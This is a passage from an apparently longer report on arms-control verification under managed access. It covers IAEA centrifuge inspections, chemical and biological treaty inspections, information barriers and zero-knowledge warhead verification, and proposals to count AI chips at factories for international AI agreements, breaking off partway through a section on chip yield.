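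Gordon, Stewart and colleagues (1981) listed options for the project in *Selection of Potential IAEA Inspection Strategies Involving Cascade Access*, using a plant planned at Portsmouth, Ohio. They considered 290 combinations of instruments, locations and working arrangements, judged 84 practicable and reduced these to ten strategies. These ranged from inspectors carrying radiation detectors through the hall every week or month to a system in which detectors on the roof or behind openings in the wall would do most of the monitoring and inspectors would rarely enter. An inspector might also take measurements while riding the overhead crane. Access to the cascade floor would provide the most useful evidence but also expose the most technology.

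Gordon and colleagues rejected having a plant employee carry a camera around the hall while an inspector gave directions from outside. The operator would control the equipment and could misrepresent where it was or what it was filming. They preferred fixed cameras, whose position and field of view an inspector could verify. The same objection applies to a data-centre employee who films server racks for a remote inspector.

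The project settled on limited-frequency unannounced access. *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives the frequencies expected for plants of up to about 1,000 tonnes of separative work a year. Durst and colleagues describe the later practice.

| Matter | Arrangement |
|---|---|
| Visits inside the cascade hall | 4–12 a year |
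| Visits outside the hall | 12–15 a year |
| Time limit | The operator must open the hall within two hours of a request |
| Permitted checks | Looking for unreported feed or withdrawal equipment and altered pipes, measuring radiation from pipes, taking swipe samples |
| Usual restrictions | No view inside the machines, and generally no video surveillance in the hall |
| Reference photographs | They stay at the plant under the joint seal of the IAEA and the national authorities |

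Inspectors can use the photographs to notice a changed pipe without removing any pictures of the hall from the plant. Each plant negotiates its own detailed arrangements with the IAEA, so there is no standard public route through the hall. Durst and colleagues advise designers to let inspectors walk the hall from end to end and trace the main pipes, if necessary through hatches in the floor. Some countries refuse visits at night, at weekends or on company holidays.

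Two hours gives an operator time to clear away papers and cover a display, but probably not to restore a rearranged cascade. Whether inspectors come often enough is less certain. Suppose the evidence of a violation stays visible for D days, and inspectors make v visits on random days of the year. The chance that at least one visit falls in that period is

1 − (1 − D/365)^v.

The chance is 57% for 25 days and 12 visits, 28% for ten days and 12 visits, and 11% for ten days and four visits.

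Ten days may be too long an estimate for a large plant. Goldston and colleagues modelled a plant with a capacity of 4,000 tonnes a year, divided into eight units. If one unit were converted, which might take only days, and the others supplied it, the plant could make 12 significant quantities of weapons-grade uranium a month. Boyer and colleagues concluded in 2010 that unannounced visits could work against such production only if the operator needed about 20 to 30 days to make one significant quantity, which is likely only at small plants. Larger plants would also need instruments that work while inspectors are away.

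The 1983 arrangement also did not cover undeclared feed. An operator could secretly enrich extra uranium to 5%, then send it to a hidden plant for further enrichment. Boyer, Gordon and Jo proposed an electronic "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records each cylinder as it is connected. Inspectors arrive on random days and compare the cylinders with the entries, so the operator has to make each entry before learning whether anyone will check it.

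In their example, the owner of a 1,000-tonne plant hides a fifth of its capacity and needs 19 days to make a significant quantity of low-enriched uranium. The owner avoids the two weeks of the annual inventory, so the 19 days fall within the other 351 days of the year. Inspectors need 13 random visits for a 50% chance of finding the undeclared cylinders, because 1 − (1 − 19/351)^13 is about 0.51. The IAEA later included mailboxes and random inspections in its model approach for enrichment plants.

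### What the pipes and the dust give away

Instruments can watch a plant between visits, but some of them collect more than the inspectors need.

| Method | What inspectors learn | What else it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Continuous enrichment monitor | Whether the gas in a product pipe is highly enriched | Very little, if it gives only a yes or no |
| On-line enrichment monitor | The enrichment level as the gas flows | Changes in production |
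| Load cells under cylinders | How much uranium enters and leaves | The plant's output, and with other data the output per machine |
| Swipe sample | Which enrichment levels have left traces | Past production, and sometimes the history of imported parts |

An on-line monitor measures gamma rays from uranium-235 through the pipe wall, along with the temperature and pressure of the gas. Inspectors can then calculate the enrichment. If they also have load cells, which measure weight, they can account for the uranium-235 in almost real time.

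Inspectors can also work out figures the owner may want to hide. In the plant that Goldston and colleagues modelled, each unit does 500 tonnes of separative work a year with 10,000 machines. Anyone who knows both figures can calculate that each machine does 50 kg a year, which would interest any competitor. Chip factories have the same problem with yield.

Operators therefore want to restrict what leaves the site. Goldston and colleagues suggest that each instrument could send only two bits about every six hours, to report whether it is working and whether a person needs to check the plant. In 2010, Boyer and colleagues considered coloured status lights for the same purpose, but noted that inspectors who received only the lights would have no data to confirm that the instruments had worked correctly.

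To take a swipe sample, an inspector wipes a surface with a cloth and sends the cloth to a laboratory, which measures the isotopes in particles too small to see. Uranium hexafluoride leaves such particles when it leaks and reacts with moisture in the air. The sample reveals little about how a centrifuge works, and cleaning away every particle is difficult. But the analysis takes time, and a particle doesn't show where the enrichment happened. When inspectors found highly enriched particles in Iran in 2003, Iran blamed contaminated imported parts, and later comparisons with parts from Pakistan largely supported that explanation.

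Inspecting the pipes and sampling the dust work better together than either does alone. During an unannounced inspection of Iran's Fordow plant in January 2023, IAEA inspectors saw, without looking inside a centrifuge, that Iran had connected two cascades in a way that differed substantially from its declaration. Samples taken the next day contained particles enriched to as much as 83.7%, although the declared maximum was 60%. Iran called the higher enrichment an unintended fluctuation.

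### The covered machines at Resende

Brazil had not taken part in the Hexapartite project. In 2004 it was preparing to start an enrichment plant at Resende, in the state of Rio de Janeiro, with centrifuges developed by its navy. Brazil put panels around the machines and refused to let IAEA inspectors see them, saying it had to protect its own technology, but the IAEA wanted a fuller view.

The panels mattered because one large enough to hide a centrifuge could also hide an extra pipe or a cylinder, although inspectors had no need to study parts such as bearings. Inspectors can learn something even from the outside of a centrifuge, since its height limits the length of the rotor, which affects how much work the machine can do.

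After an inspection visit in October, the two sides reached an agreement in November 2004. The centrifuges remained covered, but inspectors could see the pipes, valves and connections around them. This met the inspection's main need without revealing Brazil's most important secret. Some critics suspected that the panels also concealed how much of the design had come from abroad. Inspectors could not settle that question under the compromise, but it was outside the purpose of a routine inspection.

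Argentina and Brazil also inspect each other's nuclear plants, according to Hiroshima for Peace's *Hiroshima Report 2024* (2024), so a neighbour as well as an international agency can accept limits of this kind. Brazil has still declined to sign the Additional Protocol, which would give the IAEA wider access. The Office of Technology Assessment's *Nuclear Safeguards and the International Atomic Energy Agency* (1995) identified states' reluctance to give up more sovereignty as the most fundamental limit on improving the agency's ability to detect weapons programmes.

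### The Additional Protocol and chemical inspections

The IAEA approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997, after the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Under the protocol, inspectors can ask to visit any place on a declared nuclear site, as well as certain other locations. They normally give 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site for another inspection.

Under Article 7, a state can ask for managed access to prevent the spread of sensitive nuclear information, to meet safety or security requirements, or to protect commercial secrets. The restrictions must not stop inspectors from getting credible assurance that the location has no undeclared nuclear material or activities. For example, a company can cover the display that shows a machine's speed, but it can't cite commercial secrecy to keep inspectors out of an entire suspicious building.

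Durst and colleagues say that when the state submits its declaration, it must identify the places where it wants such limits, but Article 7 makes this optional. Early notice helps both sides, because an inspector who finds an unexpected cover can't easily tell a trade secret from a violation. If the owner hides too much, the inspectors may be unable to reach a conclusion, and the matter can go to the IAEA's Board of Governors.

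The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, contains a more detailed set of techniques. Its inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. During a challenge inspection, which one member can request when it suspects another of a violation, the host may

- remove sensitive papers and cover displays or equipment
- log off computers and switch off screens that show data
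- restrict chemical analysis to the presence or absence of listed chemicals and their breakdown products
- let inspectors choose a number of buildings, or rooms within a building, at random
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to some areas.

If the host restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to resolve the suspicion in another way.

Inspecting only a random selection of buildings protects secrets in the others, but inspectors may miss a violation there too. If they can enter five of 20 similar buildings, a commercial secret kept in one of them has a 75% chance of staying unseen, and so does an illegal laboratory. Covering equipment can work better because it can hide the secret while leaving the evidence visible, but the host and the inspectors have to agree on what is secret and what is evidence.

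Access is also much slower than in a cascade hall. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and can then take up to 108 hours to let it inside the site perimeter, which makes five days in all. Chemical residues may survive a clean-up of that length, but papers and portable equipment are easier to remove. The host must record vehicles leaving the site during part of the wait.

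No member is publicly known to have requested a challenge inspection. A request amounts to an accusation, and an inspection that finds nothing may make a guilty state look innocent. The accused state could also request an inspection in return. The procedure may still deter some violations, but the techniques remain untested in the kind of hostile inspection the negotiators wrote them for.

Routine chemical inspections have a much longer record, with thousands carried out at industrial sites. Their scope is narrower, since inspectors mainly check whether a plant's activities match its declaration and whether it is making banned agents. Chemical companies took part in trial inspections and helped negotiators write the rules on confidentiality. Even so, the United States reserved the right to refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad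 for analysis.

### Why biology went the other way

The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 has no comparable inspection system. In 1995 its members began negotiating a protocol to add one. By 2001 the draft required declarations of certain laboratories and factories, random visits to declared sites, and investigations of suspected violations. It also allowed managed access.

On 25 July 2001 the American negotiator, Donald Mahley, rejected the draft inspection protocol to the Biological Weapons Convention, saying it "would put national security and confidential business information at risk" and would not improve verification. American drug companies had opposed random visits, but commercial secrecy was only one of several reasons for this decision. A government that doubted the inspections would catch anyone had little reason to accept even a small risk to its companies. The negotiations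 collapsed soon after the rejection.

| Case | Material to measure | Question | Owners' part in the design | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centrifuge halls | Uranium and its enrichment | Is the hall making highly enriched uranium? | Governments with the technology wrote the approach | In use since 1983 |
| Resende | The same | The same | Brazil negotiated the terms for its plant | Agreement within a year |
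| Routine chemical inspections | Listed chemicals | Does the plant match its declaration? | Companies helped test and write the rules | Thousands of inspections |
| Chemical challenge inspections | Often chemicals or residues | Is the suspected violation real? | The same companies took part | No known request |
| Biological protocol | Organisms that can multiply | Is the work for defence, medicine or weapons? | American drug companies opposed random visits | Rejected in 2001 |

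Industry's participation can't explain the whole pattern. Chemical companies contributed to the convention as a whole, but only its routine inspections have been used. Participation may also result partly from the other conditions, since a company is more willing to help design an inspection if it can see how to protect its secrets.

A larger difference is that nuclear inspectors have a measurable material to track. Uranium does not reproduce, so they can detect a missing 25 kg by checking the inventory. But a few bacteria can grow into a large stock within days, so counting what is in the freezer is almost useless for detecting diversion. Violations are also harder to identify in biology. Highly enriched uranium in a plant declared to make 5% fuel is strong evidence of a violation, whereas a fermenter growing a dangerous organism may be part of legitimate vaccine research.

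These conditions tend to occur together, and five cases are too few to separate their effects. The cases do suggest another condition that matters for managed access in particular: the owner must be able to separate the evidence from the secret. In a centrifuge hall, the evidence is mostly in the pipes and the secret is mostly inside the casing, so covering the casing can protect the secret without hiding the evidence. A sample from a drug company's fermenter may contain both, because the DNA that shows whether the organism is dangerous could also reveal a valuable production strain. Covering the fermenter would not help, so the instrument that analyses the sample would have to conceal the secret before anyone sees the result.

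## Instruments that answer one question and reveal nothing else

Since around 1990, researchers have tried to build an instrument that can check a nuclear warhead without exposing its design. Past treaties between Washington and Moscow mostly limited missiles, submarines and bombers, which are large enough to count. A treaty that required warheads to be destroyed would need a way to tell real ones from dummies, because a state could otherwise send dummies for dismantling and keep its weapons.

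Uranium and plutonium emit gamma rays at energies that differ from one isotope to another, and a detector outside a sealed container holding a weapon can record how many arrive at each energy. The spectrum depends on which isotopes are inside, how much of each there is and how they are arranged, so it could help an inspector reconstruct the weapon's design. An information barrier takes such a measurement, analyses it inside a closed box and releases only a simple result, such as a green lamp for pass or a red lamp for fail.

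### Three questions about a sealed container

In 1996 the United States, Russia and the IAEA began the Trilateral Initiative, which was meant to let the agency inspect plutonium from the two countries' weapons programmes, including pieces whose shape and composition were still classified. *Attribute Verification Systems with Information Barriers for Classified Forms of Plutonium* (Langner, Hsue and colleagues, 2001) describes the system that experts from all three parties specified. It checks whether the container holds plutonium, whether the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 is below 0.1 (a low ratio is typical of plutonium made for weapons), and whether the plutonium weighs more than an agreed threshold.

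A gamma-ray detector measures the ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239. A second detector estimates the amount of plutonium-240 by counting neutrons that arrive in bunches, which come mostly from that isotope. Suppose the container holds 0.24 kg of plutonium-240 by this estimate and the ratio is 0.06. It then holds 4 kg of plutonium-239, or about 4.2 kg of plutonium in all. If the threshold is 2 kg, the system displays "yes" three times, and the inspector learns neither the ratio nor the weight.

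The computers have no hard drives and keep secret data only in memory that loses its contents without power. If anyone opens the equipment during a secret measurement, a separate "security watchdog" cuts the power. Inspectors can watch the system measure unclassified plutonium in open mode and see all the data, but in secure mode they see only yes or no. The measuring electronics receive no signal indicating which mode is on, so a host would find it hard to program them to work correctly only during tests.

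American laboratories built two prototypes. The first ran at Los Alamos in June 1999. The second, a year later, checked six properties and measured a real weapon component in front of a Russian delegation. The delegation then chose an unclassified sample for a repeat measurement in secure mode. Both prototypes had intermittent faults that appeared only in secure mode, when the barrier hid the information engineers needed to find the cause. Langner and colleagues suggested giving the host a private display of error codes, but the inspector would then need assurance that the host couldn't use it to tamper with the system.

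The initiative ended in 2002 after 98 joint events, according to *The Trilateral Initiative* (2014), and the IAEA never began the inspections. Russian scientists kept working on their version and demonstrated a prototype in 2009.

Checking only a few agreed properties has another weakness. Glaser, Barak and Goldston point out in *A New Approach to Nuclear Warhead Verification Using a Zero-Knowledge Protocol* that a host who knows the thresholds also knows exactly which forms of cheating will pass. In the example above, the host could remove 2 kg of plutonium and still get three yeses. The alternative is to compare the item's whole radiation pattern with that of a reference item, known as a template. This method is harder to fool, but a conventional template system has to store the secret pattern between inspections.

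In 2007, Britain and Norway began the first project on information barriers to pair a nuclear-armed state with a non-nuclear one. In June 2009 they held an exercise at a mock dismantlement plant in Norway, with Norway playing the nuclear-armed host and Britain the inspector from a non-nuclear state. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reported that two jointly designed barriers were first field-tested there. The project's first device detected radioactive cobalt-60, a harmless substitute for weapons material in this setting, and a later one measured the ratio of plutonium isotopes. The partners published the later device's circuit diagrams and software for anyone to examine.

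### Whoever handles the machine last

Publishing the design doesn't prove that a particular machine follows it. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, whether through a hidden transmitter, a malfunction or data left in memory. The inspector must be sure that the lamp reflects a real measurement and that no hidden switch can turn it green. Specialists call the host's check "certification" and the inspector's check "authentication".

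Each side would like to take the machine away and open it, but the other side couldn't watch what happened to it. Whoever handles it last can alter it after the other's final check. If that is the host, the inspector can't trust the light that shows its result. Alexander Glaser, a nuclear arms-control researcher, says in Princeton University's *Vintage Apple computer system* (2019) that a host who owns the weapon, builds the machine and controls the room can design one that "always gives you a green light". If the inspector handles it last, the host has to worry about a hidden transmitter. The host also won't let the inspector take the machine home after the measurement, because its circuits may still hold traces of the secret. Rival states testing an AI model in a shared room would have the same problem with the computers in it.

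Random choice helps somewhat. Suppose the host supplies ten supposedly identical machines, and the inspector picks one at random to use and takes the other nine apart. If the host has rigged one machine, the chance that the inspector uses it is only 10%. The host would do better to rig all ten in a way the inspector can't find, and a modern processor with billions of transistors offers many places to hide an alteration.

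Kütt and Glaser (2019), in *Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons*, built an information barrier around an Apple IIe, a home computer from the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has only 4,237 transistors, which leaves little room for hidden functions, and enthusiasts have photographed and mapped the whole circuit. The processor also dates from the 1970s, before anyone had designed such a warhead inspection, so it is implausible that someone planted a flaw in it to defeat one.

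The machine records 262,144 gamma rays in two to three minutes, sorts them into twelve energy groups and compares the count M in each group with the template's count T. It adds up

(M − T)²/T

over the twelve groups and fails the item if the total is too high. If the template has 10,000 counts in one group and the item has 10,300, that group adds 9 to the total, whereas random noise would typically add one or two. On the spectra that Kütt and Glaser compared, the old computer performed about as well as a modern detector system.

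This reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The Apple needs two new circuit boards to connect it to the detector, and both sides have to trust those too. An inspector also has to confirm that the chip is a 6502, since a modern chip could fit inside the same casing. The machine also still has to store a secret template. Kütt and Glaser found that, after thirty years of research, no information barrier had satisfied both a host and an inspector.

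### Two bags of marbles

An information barrier measures the secret and then hides it. A zero-knowledge proof convinces the verifier that a claim is true without revealing anything else, so its result contains no secret to hide. Philippe, Barak and Glaser (2015) credit the idea to the computer scientists Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, who introduced it in the 1980s for digital data.

Glaser and his co-authors explain it with marbles. Alice, the prover, has two bags with 30 marbles each. She wants to convince Bob, the verifier, that the numbers are equal without telling him what they are. She prepares ten pairs of buckets, putting the same large random number of marbles into both buckets of a pair and using a new number for each pair. Bob picks nine pairs, counts the marbles and finds that the two buckets in each pair match. Alice then empties one bag into each bucket of the last pair, and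 Bob counts again. If both buckets now hold 6,218 marbles, he can be fairly confident that the bags were equal, but he can't tell whether each held 30 or 300.

If the bags were unequal, Alice would have to prepare one pair of buckets with the opposite difference and hope that Bob left that pair uncounted. Her chance of success is 1 in 10, and it falls to 1 in 1,000 over three repetitions with fresh buckets.

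Bob learns nothing else because he could have made a similar record himself by choosing a large random number and copying it. For the same reason, his record can't convince anyone who wasn't there. *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, a review by Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, describes this as a drawback for arms control, because other countries may want evidence that the two governments haven't faked the result together. In principle, a developer can use digital versions of such proofs to support claims about an AI model's calculations, though they require a lot of computation.

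### A thousand bubbles at every position

In *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (*Nature*, 2014), Glaser, Barak and Goldston applied the idea to warheads, with neutrons in place of marbles. Their detectors are tubes of gel full of tiny droplets on the verge of boiling. A fast neutron that hits a droplet can turn it into a visible bubble. A camera can count the bubbles, so the detector itself needs no electronics. Bubbles from separate exposures add up in the same tube.

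An earlier paper by Glaser, Barak and Goldston, *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, describes the procedure. It works as follows with one reference warhead and one item to check.

1. The inspector selects a reference warhead from a deployed missile, and both objects go into sealed containers.
2. The two sides agree on a number of bubbles, N_max, usually the count that a detector would record with nothing in front of the neutron beam.
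3. The inspector announces how to turn the containers and where to place the detectors.
4. The host, who knows the design, works out how many bubbles the genuine warhead should produce at each position. In private, the host exposes the detectors to enough neutrons to make up the difference from N_max, then covers them. Each position gets two detectors with the same preload.
5. The inspector decides at random which detector of each pair to use with the reference and which with the item.
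6. The host exposes both objects to the beam, and the two sides count the bubbles.

Suppose N_max is 1,000 and a dishonest host has replaced some dense metal with a lighter one that stops fewer neutrons.

| Detector position | Bubbles from a genuine warhead | Preload | Total for a genuine warhead | Total for the fake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behind dense metal | 300 | 700 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
| Behind thin metal | 600 | 400 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
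| Beside the warhead | 1,000 | 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

A genuine warhead gives a total of about 1,000 bubbles at every detector, which the inspector knew before the measurement began. The totals vary slightly because neutrons arrive at random. They follow a Poisson distribution, whose standard deviation is the square root of the average, here about 32 bubbles. The fake's total of 1,100 is about 3.2 standard deviations above the average. A genuine warhead would produce a count that high at a given detector less than once in a thousand tries.

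The noise must not reveal anything either. If the host preloaded exactly 700 bubbles every time, only the 300 from the warhead would vary. Their variance would also be about 300, so an inspector who saw many totals could calculate the variance and learn the secret count. The protocol therefore requires the preload to vary at random as well. Its variance of 700 and the measurement's variance of 300 add up to 1,000, the same at every position whatever the warhead contains.

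Glaser and colleagues simulated the test on a British practice object with 7.75 kg of tungsten and no nuclear material. When they replaced the tungsten with lead, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch the fake more than 99% of the time, with false alarms for 5% of genuine items. The *Nature* paper used 5,000 bubbles per detector, which cuts the noise from 3.2% of the count to 1.4%. *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification* (Glaser and Goldston, 2015) also includes a simulation in which a thief has removed only 543 grams, or 7%, of the tungsten.

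A host might try to give the fake its own preload, with 600 bubbles instead of 700 behind the dense metal, so that the fake reaches 1,000. However, the host can't control which detector the inspector uses with which object. Half the time the fake will get the wrong one and show 1,100, while the reference shows 900. The fake's chance of passing five independent rounds is 1 in 32, or about 3%.

A failed test also exposes some of the secret, because the totals show where the two objects differ. Glaser and colleagues see this as a deterrent to cheating, but an honest host can reveal the same information by accident. In the extreme case, described by Marleau and colleagues, the neutron source never switches on and the detectors show only their preloads. In the table these are 700, 400 and 0, which form a photographic negative of the warhead. If a container is slightly out of line, the edges of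 the parts inside show up, and even errors too small to notice in one test could add up to a picture over many tests.

One remedy is to shuffle the detectors before anyone counts them, which hides where any difference occurred. Glaser and Goldston also propose a commitment scheme that needs no computer. The inspector photographs the detectors without looking at them and leaves the film undeveloped, and the host then checks privately that the counts reveal no secrets. If the host releases the detectors, the inspector can compare them with the developed film to check that nobody has altered them. But the host could also withhold a failed result, so the two sides would need a rule for that case.

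### From metal cubes to isotopes

Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tried the method with real neutrons at Princeton (*A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, 2016). Their stand-in for a warhead was an arrangement of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. They tested one identical arrangement and four fakes, with ten exposures for each and an N_max of 1,191. They added up the squared deviations from N_max, each divided by its expected variance. This score should be around seven for a genuine item, one for each detector.

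| Object under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores as high |
|---|---|---|
| Identical to the reference | 6.6 | 47% |
| Left and right swapped | 453 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube added | 133 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube removed | 88 | Practically zero |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.9 | 1.3% |

The last fake would fail a test set to wrongly reject 5% of genuine items, but pass one set to wrongly reject only 1%. Philippe and colleagues suggest a stricter criterion or repeated tests for differences this small. The fake was hard to detect partly because calibrating the detectors and measuring the reference added noise, which raised the typical deviation from about 35 bubbles to 54. More calibration would reduce this noise.

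They also worked out the odds for larger batches. If a host presents n objects, of which only the reference is genuine, and prepares matching preloads for all the fakes, the chance of escape is at most

1/n + β(1 − 1/n),

where β is the chance that a mismatched object passes. With ten objects and β at 10%, this comes to 19%, and further rounds would lower it.

The experiment used a single viewing angle, a single neutron energy and no nuclear material. The lack of nuclear material matters because high-energy neutrons distinguish poorly between uranium-235 and uranium-238, so a host might keep the valuable isotope and hand over the other. Glaser and Goldston propose adding a second beam of slower neutrons. In their simulations, it could distinguish a sphere of 93.7% plutonium-239 from an otherwise identical sphere of 81.2%.

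A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) has built its approach on isotopes from the start. *Reconstructions of Single Pixel X-Ray Transforms with Applications in Nuclear-Disarmament Verification* (2026) describes a version in which a beam of high-energy photons passes through a warhead and hits a foil. Each isotope absorbs photons at characteristic energies. The more of an isotope the warhead contains, the fewer photons of those energies reach the foil, and the less the same isotope in the foil glows. The host chooses the foil's composition and keeps it secret, so the inspector can compare the glow for two warheads but can't calculate what either contains. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* (2017) reports a proof-of-concept experiment that distinguished substitutes for genuine warheads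 from hoaxes.

The MIT researchers have since turned to slow neutrons, which isotopes of uranium, plutonium and tungsten also absorb at characteristic energies. After they simulated the method, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) reported an experimental test of its feasibility. Slower neutrons take longer to reach the detector, so their arrival times reveal their energies, but a full record of those times would reveal too much about the warhead. In *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and an Analog Information Barrier*, Kowitt, Moore and colleagues (2026) built another information barrier, this time with no processor to inspect. Its circuit of separate analogue components counts neutrons only within a few chosen energy ranges and never records the rest.

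### Where the reference warhead comes from

All the template methods show only that objects match, not that they are warheads. Marleau and colleagues observe that every item a host presents could be identical because every container is empty. They saw no way to avoid needing a reference that the inspector already accepts as genuine.

Zero-knowledge measurements can't supply that first assurance, so it has to come from the warhead's history. If an inspector picks a deployed missile without warning, its warhead is probably real, since a state that armed its missiles with dummies would weaken its own defences. Princeton University's *PPPL and Princeton scientists developing novel system for verifying nuclear warheads* (2013) describes a variant in which the inspector adds several warheads from deployed missiles to a large batch. If at least one of those warheads is real and all the items in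 the batch match, then every item is real.

The bubble method also needs the reference warhead at every later inspection, because the inspector never gets a recording to use instead. Seals, cameras and guards would have to maintain continuity of knowledge from the missile to the test room and until dismantling ends, perhaps years later. If a seal broke, the inspector would have to select another warhead from a missile. Each warhead design needs its own reference, and if the host has already withdrawn a design from service, no deployed missile carries a warhead the inspector could select.

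## Counting chips where they are made

Several proposals for agreements on AI would have inspectors track specialised chips much as they track uranium, starting with a count at the factory.

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) made an early and detailed case for this. Baker reviewed the inspection systems for non-proliferation, American and Russian missile limits, and nuclear test bans. The strongest system in each group had no known major failure, though an earlier version of the IAEA's system repeatedly missed secret sites. He concluded that, with preparation, checking AI hardware would raise no problem harder than those nuclear inspectors had already managed. Governments would have to develop affordable ways to check chips without exposing users' data, and set up a limited system early, with powers they could extend quickly.

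The nuclear record is weaker evidence than it looks because it omits any violation that nobody found. Baker also expected governments to accept less of a burden for AI than for nuclear weapons, whose effects everyone had seen before negotiations began.

### Does the nuclear method carry over?

The argument that it does has four premises:

1. Large AI projects need scarce, specialised hardware.
2. That hardware comes from a few factories.
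3. Inspectors can count it without learning how to make it.
4. The count limits what a state can do.

Large projects currently need a lot of hardware. Google trained its 2022 language model PaLM on about 6,000 chips over two months, and Baker took 10,000 to 100,000 chips, running for a year, as the scale of a serious violation. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computing. If, for illustration, their methods became three times as efficient every year, a project that needed 90,000 chips today would need 10,000 in two years. A count with an error of 20,000 chips would soon be too rough to detect such a project. The IAEA's threshold for plutonium, the 8 kg it treats as enough for a bomb, doesn't change like this. Baker suggests lowering the limit on chips as efficiency improves, but this only helps if the counting becomes more accurate too.

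A developer might also use gaming cards or ordinary processors. *Verification for International AI Governance* argues that AI chips greatly outperform other hardware, so a developer who switched would need more time and electricity. Switching would still be possible, however, and Baker's own cost estimates assume that consumer chips offer no loophole. Developers may also learn to train one model across many small sites. This would hinder a search for large data centres more than a count of chips, since spreading 10,000 chips across fifty buildings doesn't change their number. Partly for this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres.

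The small number of factories is the strongest part of the argument. Baker judged the advanced chip supply chain to be much more concentrated than uranium's. He found that TSMC, Samsung, Intel and SMIC each reported fewer than 20 modern factories, while the IAEA carried out about 2,900 inspections a year. A state could build a new factory, but a leading one costs well over $10 billion, takes years to build and depends on machines from a few suppliers. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025) therefore proposes watching for new construction and controlling chipmaking machines and blank wafers. These measures become less effective if a state learns to make its own machines, and export controls give China a strong reason to try.

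Unlike nuclear material, chips give off no telltale radiation, and Baker found no obvious counterpart to the particles that enrichment plants leave behind. To the naked eye, a wafer of AI chips looks much like a wafer of phone chips. Stolen chips also take up little space. Before packaging, 120,000 large dies (bare pieces of silicon) weigh about 170 kg and would fit in the boot of a family car. However, a chip can carry a unique serial number, which uranium can't. The number makes a declared chip easy to recognise later, but it doesn't help with one that left the factory before anyone recorded it.

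A state can't run more chips than it has, so a reliable count would give an upper limit on its computing. The limit would have to allow for chips it already owned, smuggled in or rented abroad. The old stock would matter less if production grew fast. If output doubled every year, then after two years the monitored chips would make up three quarters of all those ever produced. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would let its executive council cap annual production, so that no party could build up enough factory capacity to break out of the agreement quickly. Even with a cap, the count would show only how much computing a state could do, not what it used the chips for.

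### Five places to count

Inspectors could count at several stages, and each stage would expose different secrets.

| Point | Main suppliers | What inspectors could count | Secret at risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lithography machines | ASML for the most advanced; Nikon and Canon also make older types | Machines delivered, wafers printed | Machine settings, each factory's capacity |
| Leading foundries | TSMC, Samsung, Intel; SMIC in China | Wafers started and finished | Yield, customers' orders |
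| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung, Micron; CXMT in China is developing its own | Stacks shipped, and to whom | Stacking yield, prices |
| Advanced packaging | TSMC, ASE, Amkor | Finished packages, with the dies and stacks in each | Packaging losses, capacity reserved for each customer |
| Final test | ASE, King Yuan Electronics, using machines from Advantest and Teradyne | Working chips, by serial number | Failure rates, how many chips reach each speed |

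Lithography machines print circuit patterns on wafers with light. The most advanced ones use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and only ASML makes them. Each is about the size of a bus and hard to hide. If one machine prints 160 wafers an hour, runs 80% of the time and has to print each wafer 20 times, it can process about 56,000 wafers a year, enough for some 2.4 million large AI chips at a yield of 70%. The same machine can also print phone chips, so counting machines gives a very loose upper limit on AI chip production.

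Foundries, which make chips to other companies' designs, know how many wafers they process but closely guard their order books. Some export rules already depend on those figures. A US rule of January 2026 opened the way for sales to China of Nvidia's H200, a powerful AI chip, on conditions set out in the Federal Register. The exporter had to certify that the sales would not take foundry capacity away from American customers, and shipments to China and Macau could not exceed half the number sold for use in the United States. An outsider would need confidential production and sales figures to check whether either condition was met.

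High-bandwidth memory is a more specific sign of AI chips, because few other products use it. The United States began controlling exports of it in December 2024, after years of concentrating on processors, according to Mondaq's *The Persistence Of (High Bandwidth) Memory*. But some AI chips do not use it, and inspectors who relied on memory alone would miss them.

Packaging is probably the best single place to count, since the dies and memory are joined there and inspectors can see what product they form. If inspectors counted only dies, a customer could exploit the packaging step. *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a rule from the US Bureau of Industry and Security, describes how. At the time, more than 50 billion transistors on a chip with high-bandwidth memory counted as a warning sign. A customer could order a die just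 below that number, then pay a separate company to build it into a package above the legal performance limit.

Final test gives the cleanest count of working chips, but it comes last, so it misses anything that disappeared on the way.

Inspectors would need the consent of the governments concerned, whichever stage they chose to inspect. In November 2026 the United States and nine partners signed a declaration on protecting AI supply chains. VOA (2026) lists Japan and South Korea among the signatories, but not Taiwan or the Netherlands, home to TSMC and ASML. Taiwan poses a further difficulty because China claims it and would not accept it as a separate party to a treaty. But there is a precedent for inspections in Taiwan, where the IAEA has inspected nuclear plants since the 1970s under an arrangement that involves the United States.

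### What two points of yield can hide

The balance for a chip factory starts with the number of dies on a wafer, which anyone can estimate from the size of the finished chip. For a wafer of radius r and a die of area A, a common approximation is

dies per wafer ≈ πr²/A − 2πr/√(2A).

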